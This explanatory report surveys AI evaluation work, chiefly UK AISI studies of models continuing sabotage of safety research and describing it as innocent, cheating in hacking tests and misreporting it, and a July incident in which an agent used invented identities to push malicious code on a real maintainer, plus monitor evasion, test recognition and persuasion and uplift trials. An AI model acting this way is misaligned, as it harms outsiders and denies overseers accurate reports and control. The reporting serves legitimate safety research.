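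Real cases don't settle how much AI helps people carry out attacks. ABC News mentioned gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings, and users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with the help of an Anthropic model and failed. The shootings show that violent people turn to AI for help, but not that the gunmen needed it. Access to a capable model wasn't enough for the users in Yemen to build the missiles.

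Hassan is in line to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, according to Raw Story. Congress would then have to define "adequate". A rule requiring safeguards that nobody can bypass would have barred every system in UK AISI's December 2025 report. Congress could instead require safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, for each kind of misuse and after each major update. To choose the number, it would need to know how much harm a successful jailbreak makes possible.

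## Tests of what models do without being asked

GAO's investigators were trying to get attack plans. UK AISI also tests whether a model does harm when nobody asks it to, for example by cheating or by attacking a stranger's computer. These tests concern alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

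### Ability and tendency

A behaviour test is meant to measure how often a model misbehaves in the settings where people will use it, so an unusual prompt can make the results misleading. This isn't a problem in a capability test, where one genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

The rate depends on the mix of situations. Suppose a model deletes other people's files without permission in 10 percent of the tasks that look impossible and in 0.1 percent of the rest. If 1 percent of an office's tasks look impossible, the model's overall rate there is

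0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

In a test where half the tasks look impossible, the same model's rate is about 5 percent, or 25 times as high. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't convert one into the other without knowing what share of the tasks looks impossible in each case.

In April 2026, AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's input also affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it flatters or agrees with users. A model may behave differently when it interprets the situation as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Face recognition software can't do this, which is one reason NIST's error rates are easier to interpret.

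### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies use their own models to help with research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could do damage that nobody noticed for a long time. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, tested four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 invented scenarios where the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. The model did each task from start to finish without human help. Other AI models then searched the records for sabotage, and people reviewed the flagged cases.

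The reviewers found no sabotage by any of the four models. If a model went through each of the 297 scenarios once, that result would still be consistent with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1 percent, and this limit would apply only to situations like those tested.

The April result is more informative than one from November 2025, when the AI Security Institute also found no sabotage. In the earlier tests, two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in certain safety research, so they had no chance to sabotage the tasks they refused. In the April tests, the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, hardly ever refused.

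UK AISI also tested what a model does when sabotage is already under way. A separate model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it. The testers cut this record off at various points and presented it to the tested model as its own earlier work. The model could then expose the sabotage or carry on.

Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, its output presented the work as innocent in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know the reason for this difference.

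These percentages don't predict how often sabotage will happen, because models rarely take over a task in which sabotage has already begun. But this could happen in a company where several models work on the same project, and a buyer there would much prefer Opus 4.7's record to Mythos Preview's.

All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked. According to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, every model classified all the continuation records as tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one in the middle of a job. But the result still weakens the reassuring findings, because a model that did recognise the test might have behaved well for that reason.

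### Cheating in the hacking tests

Cheating is easier to study than sabotage because it turns up in tests that testers are already running, so they don't have to invent a scenario for it. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as an action outside the scope of the task, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. For example, if the task is to break into a target machine to get a flag, it is cheating to search the web for a published solution or to attack the machine that runs the test.

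The institute used a language model to check the full record of each attempt, both the reasoning and the actions, and label any cheating. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and ran it on cases that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed.

They describe the resulting rates as lower bounds, which is right only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a model cheats in a share *r* of its attempts, and the monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones. The measured rate is then

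*m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)

If the true rate *r* is 10 percent and the monitor catches 80 percent of those cases (*s*) with no false alarms, the measured rate is 8 percent, which is too low. If the monitor also flags 3 percent of honest attempts, the measured rate is 10.7 percent, which is slightly too high.

Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, and UK AISI concluded that the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

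The researchers also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Such questions can't catch this misunderstanding, because a model that mistook a shortcut for a legitimate move will probably classify it the same way afterwards.

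Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, helped only partly. Models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Cheating matters for the hacking results too. UK AISI states that its staff read the records for all its published capability evaluations and that, "to the best of our knowledge", no undetected cheating affected the published results. It needs that qualification because reviewers can't count cheating they failed to recognise. Still, a reviewer who can follow each step from the first login to the flag has a fairly good chance of spotting a shortcut. Cheating would be harder to spot in areas such as safety research, where there is no flag to find and a poor result can look like a good one. It can also ruin an evaluation. The institute reports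 that cheating significantly affected tests of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, the nonprofit that also measures time horizons.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July

Four days after publishing the cheating study, UK AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, testing seven models in a total of 122 runs. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

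According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, which anyone can use and propose changes to. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

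The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and no agent had broken out of a sealed environment.

The table gives the rate for each model, with intervals from the exact method used for the hacking results.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | True rates that fit (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
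| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | below 1% to 15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% | 0 |

The number of runs is more informative than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to such behaviour, the probability of GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for at most one of the ten runs would have been less than 2 percent.

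That calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. GPT-5.6 Sol might have behaved better if no other company's model had run before it. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

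The rates are even weaker evidence about ordinary use, because UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it does in capability tests, and hadn't told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem to the agent that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. That makes the exercise much more like the test full of impossible tasks than like the office, though it can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

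One of these conditions, the reduced filtering, also applies to customers invited to use Mythos 5, though they don't necessarily use it in attack exercises. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and supplies it without the filters built into Fable 5, the related model it sells to the public.

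### The developers' accounts and the new rules

OpenAI confirmed the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second, the model exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, but the set-up didn't work. OpenAI added that the prompt had listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents were therefore clearly told their targets but given no rule about the rest of the internet.

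In the same post, OpenAI described a different failure at Irregular, the private testing company. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access, and the invented name of the target happened to match a real web address. A model then broke into the real website. The testers were mostly at fault, because the model had been told to attack a target of that name, whereas nobody had given Mythos 5 any reason to target the maintainer.

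*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recalls that the company disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and attributed the internet access in them to a faulty third-party test environment. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 in the British incident. Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

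Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that some commentators suspected the companies' own disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This suspicion fits the July incident badly, because a government body discovered and disclosed it, and the disclosure embarrassed that body as much as the developers.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations while they ran, and rethink how it designs them before resuming. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that UK AISI had made these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. According to iTnews, UK AISI had also begun scanning about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour missed at the time.

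### Why Mythos 5 carried on

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had good reason to believe they were, its behaviour would look more like the mistake at Irregular. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

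The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person.

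With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of 86 percent or more. Its good answers were therefore very little help in predicting what it would do.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They rightly call this concerning, since a model should obey such an instruction every time. But the drop from 25 runs to 3 also suggests that an explicit rule helps a great deal. UK AISI had given the agents no such rule about the internet in July.

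Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where their answers described it as harmful to real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and behaviour appeared only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

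Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In some answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's.

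The team concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that lets the model finish its task influences how it treats the evidence. The team points out that every invalid argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker support than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for the truth had good evidence and less need of bad arguments. The comparison between models is more convincing. Less capable models from the same company made fewer of these errors, so a simple lack of ability can't explain them. The team suspects that training rewarded finishing the task too heavily, but it didn't have the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

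This kind of reasoning also makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by monitoring a model's chain of thought. If the written reasoning describes an attack on a real person as part of a game, a monitor may accept the description. Anthropic found that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents. AISI had already published a report in May 2026 on how overseeing AI systems in general might become harder.

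### A hundred simulated scenarios

One incident can't show whether the behaviour is common, so UK AISI built an evaluation of 100 scenarios. In each, the model gets a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Everything outside the model is simulated, and Anthropic's Opus 5 generates the replies of websites and people. The testers record whether the model attempts a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that the target is likely to install) and whether it aims this attack at outsiders.

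The institute first used the evaluation on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, with its cyber filters off. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The figure was 29.2 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The October investigation gave 32 percent for the same model, a difference small enough to be chance, and added seven others:

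| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
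| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the last column suggests that this is for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect a lack of ability or opportunity, and it might attack in a slightly easier scenario. Opus 4.8's rate of 8 percent is probably too low, because it reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

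Mythos 5's rate of 60 percent is almost three times its July rate, even though the July figure counts unsanctioned actions of any kind. The simulated exercises always begin after a string of failures, which may make a model more likely to try unusual approaches. Neither figure is the model's general rate of attacking outsiders.

### When a model suspects that nothing is real

These results can be distorted in either direction. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it infers that its surroundings are simulated and nobody would get hurt, but it may behave better than it otherwise would if it infers that someone is testing its alignment.

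The danger of overstating the problem is greatest for GPT-6 Astra. In 89 percent of its 300 runs, or about 267, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. About 96 runs ended in an attempted attack, and only about 33 runs lacked such a statement, so at least 63 of the attacks came from runs in which the model had described the results as fake. In the other 33 runs, the published totals fit any attack rate from zero to 100 percent. The evaluation therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra ignores the limits of its task in a simulation, but it can't show how often the model would do so on the real internet.

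The results for the newer Anthropic models may err in the opposite direction, by making the models look safer than they are. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of its runs, while its successors mentioned it much more often and hardly ever attacked. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a better ability to recognize tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. That caution seems right, because their data include no runs in which the newer models faced the same temptation without clues that it was a test.

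In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was fake, which is a strong reason not to disregard an attack just because the model has written that its target is fake. UK AISI recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, across the company's alignment tests as a whole, the model was less prone to break security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. But UK AISI found it several times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to attack outsiders in a simulated hacking exercise. Both findings could be correct, because OpenAI's covers many kinds of restrictions and UK AISI's covers one kind of temptation. OpenAI's result may be more relevant to a company that wants a model for office work, while UK AISI's is more relevant to one that plans to let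 the model look for security flaws on a live network.

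## Experiments with human participants

Unlike GAO's covert test, several experiments that government bodies have run or funded include a control group of people who do not use the AI system.

### What random assignment adds

A benchmark score measures how well a model performs alone. The model's effect on its users also depends on what they ask it, whether they notice its mistakes and how well they would have done without it. Comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate that effect either, because people choose whether to use the model.

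Suppose pupils who use a homework chatbot average 70 in a test, and pupils who don't use it average 60. That gap has two parts:

gap between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

If the pupils who used the chatbot are keener and would have scored 66 without it, the chatbot added 4 points, and the other 6 points of the difference would have existed anyway. But nobody can observe the 66, because those pupils did use the chatbot.

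Assigning the chatbot by coin toss, as the cookery teacher did with the recipe app, makes the two groups roughly equal in keenness and in ways the researchers never thought of. The gap that would have existed without the chatbot is then zero on average, and chance gaps get smaller as the groups get bigger. This works only if researchers compare the whole groups, because the pupils who finish the course in one group may be keener than those who finish it in the other.

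### Political persuasion

UK AISI used this method to find out how far AI models can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Science* published the work in December 2025 (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025).

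Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the statement with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. The control group had no such conversation.

The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted participants' opinions by 11.8 points relative to the control group. The shift was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month after the conversation.

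The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
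| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

These figures come from different sets of models, so they don't give an exact ranking. Still, tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. Extra training had a larger effect, and it let a model small enough to run on a laptop match or beat the older GPT-4o.

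In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI wrote that persuasiveness rises with size both in the open models and in the companies' finished products. The paper has good evidence of this only for the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. For the companies' products, the estimated gain from ten times the computing power was 0.3 points, with a plausible range from −1.2 to 1.9, so size may make no difference.

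Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so the evidence that more claims increase persuasion is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the instructions.

The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of their claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model and methods, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

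The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce 20 or more facts in a short conversation.

### Chatbots as a source of political information

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this ordinary use for UK AISI in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They surveyed 2,499 people in the four days after Britain's July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent had used them to look for political information relevant to their vote, which the researchers equate to up to 13 percent of eligible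 voters. But only 9 percent of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54 percent for television, so the 13 percent is best read as a high estimate.

The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. In the main trial, participants rated true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of the four topics, some with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again.

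Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. On the study's statistical scale, doing research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The best estimate is that the two work about equally well, but the data also fit a chatbot benefit anywhere from about a third smaller to half larger than that of search. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and search users took 20.

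In a separate trial, GPT-4o changed participants' beliefs no more when researchers told it to flatter or persuade than when it had its normal instructions. This does not necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, which compared participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants in this trial were also researching a topic for themselves and rating statements of fact, and beliefs about facts may be harder to shift than opinions about policy.

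Luettgau and colleagues note that they tested few models and left out those known for strong political bias. Their chatbots mostly couldn't search the web, and many search engines now put an AI summary at the top of the page. One author worked at Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 was in the trial. UK AISI treats the effect of chatbots on belief in misinformation as an open question, because other studies have found more harm.

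### Why neither study is evidence about election results

Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with statements, not votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still disagrees with the statement, and someone who changes their mind about rail fares may still vote for the same party. In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side. The participants were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics at length with an AI outside a survey.

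Luettgau and colleagues asked people who had used chatbots for politics about their voting intentions, and 60 percent said they felt no influence from the chatbots. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the survey had no control group.

Estimating the effect on an election requires knowing how many voters use chatbots and how many of those change their vote as a result. In a constituency with 50,000 voters, if 13 percent used chatbots, that would be 6,500 people. If a net 2 percent of them switched from one leading candidate to the other, 130 votes would move and the margin would change by 260, which could decide a very close seat but would make no difference in most others. The 2 percent is invented for illustration, and neither study measured anything that could replace it.

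### Uplift in biology, chemistry and hacking

Uplift studies use the same comparison to test whether AI helps people do something dangerous. In one, UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how well people do without AI. If 20 percent of the internet group succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did. If 50 percent of the internet group succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be 82 percent.

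Laboratory work requires practical skill as well as a plan. UK AISI has run internal studies in real laboratories and reports that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, though it has published few details. It also reports that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but nobody assigned them to do so, and persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

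The American government's Los Alamos National Laboratory has also piloted this kind of study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a genetic engineering exercise with bacteria, in which some employees with no laboratory experience had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The researchers warn that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

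In chemistry, UK AISI's trends report relies mainly on question sets that compare models with experts. Models score well on these, but the scores don't measure how much a model would help a non-expert.

UK AISI also paid the research institute RAND for a randomised trial on hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 157 participants access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks provide little evidence about whether AI helps.

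Among novices who finished an attack, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes everyone who did not finish. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured how much the models help with safeguards in place, which may be less than they could help without them.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

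The largest published trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), did not come from a government. It randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models running without their safety filters. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance, using non-pathogenic materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

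Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. They calculate that at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are consistent with anything from a cut in the success rate of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

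Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

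Even so, the result is far from what benchmarks had led people to expect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

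AI seems to help more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and even experts. UK AISI's result for written plans fits this pattern.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded the laboratory trial along with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. AI developers have an interest in a finding that their products add little danger. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from, so it would have been hard for anyone's preferences to affect the main result.

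### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) also has people interact with AI systems, but its pilot had no control group. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips.

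NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer asked the application questions from a fixed script. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by revealing the end of a series. In field testing, ordinary users asked for what they wanted and then filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

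The tasks are proxies for more serious ones. NIST (2025) told red teamers that a spoiler represents other information a system should withhold, such as personal data or dangerous knowledge. Using spoilers makes the test safe to run and publish, but developers may protect spoilers and sensitive information in different ways, so an application that reveals a drama's ending may still protect medical records well.

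Trained annotators and the testers themselves judged the conversations, and NIST turned their answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. It published example scores for three applications:

| Level of testing | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
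| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did badly on the script of eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, but ordinary users were fairly happy with it. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may cope badly with scripted questions, or that the script may not resemble real use. The script is the better guide if users are overlooking serious problems, such as wheat in a recipe for someone with coeliac disease, but users' opinions are more informative if nobody ever asks questions like the scripted ones. The pilot can't distinguish between these explanations, and the high score from users was based on a small sample.

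NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful, because each did a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the method doesn't yet account for uncertainty and so can't rank models. In the first round of annotation, annotators were undecided in 111 of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken its rules. The programme's leader at the time told AFCEA, an association for military and government communications, that ARIA was not designed for oversight or certification.

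According to the consultancy ML Strategies, NIST originally planned in 2024 to run field tests with hundreds or thousands of people in test or control conditions. The pilot had only 19 users and no control group, so it can show that the method is workable and that results from the three levels can conflict, but not whether AI helped anyone plan better meals. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

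### How quickly the results go out of date

Experiments with people take months, and the models change in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, so the AI group finished with a different set of models from the one it started with. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released several newer models.

The hacking trial's results became outdated even faster. The trial began in September 2025, and RAND published it in May 2026. At the growth rate that UK AISI estimated in February, the best models' time horizon for hacking would have more than tripled in those eight months. By May, Mythos Preview had also completed The Last Ones without human help. The fact that novices mostly failed with GPT-5 is therefore little reassurance about what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

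Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Findings that AI helps or persuades people tend to stay valid longer than findings that it doesn't. If a 2025 model could shift opinions by 10 points, a more capable one probably can too, unless its developer has trained it not to. People who have used chatbots for years may also get more out of the same model than the novices of 2025 did.

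The control group is also becoming harder to create. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI at times. As fewer people search without AI, a government learns less about what a new model adds to people's existing tools by comparing it with the plain internet. A trial could instead compare the new model with last year's, but the difference would probably be smaller and would take more participants to detect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial, recommends repeating such studies regularly to track both the models and their users.

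## Trials in government offices and data from real use

A department that wants to know whether an AI product suits its staff usually buys some licences, hands them out and asks people how they got on, rather than running a randomised experiment. In late 2024 the British civil service did this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot drafts and summarises text, takes meeting notes and searches the user's files.

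### Two trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The larger trial covered twelve organisations. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), staff reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, and 82 percent said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

One of the twelve, the Department for Business and Trade, also studied its own licence holders. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Copilot saved a little time on most tasks, but the evaluators found no evidence that this had made the department more productive.

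| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Duration | 3 months | 3 months |
| Evidence | 7,115 survey replies, usage data, 5 focus groups | 300 one-week diaries, usage data, 19 interviewees, 11 observed sessions |
| Measure of time saved | Staff estimate per day | Staff estimate per task, corrected for wasted and extra work |

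In the cross-government survey, staff picked a band for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. It added that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 working days a year.

People who answered the survey seem to have used Copilot more than people who didn't. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20 percent of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive people saved no time, and the other non-respondents saved as much as the respondents, the average saving for all licence holders would be about 21 minutes.

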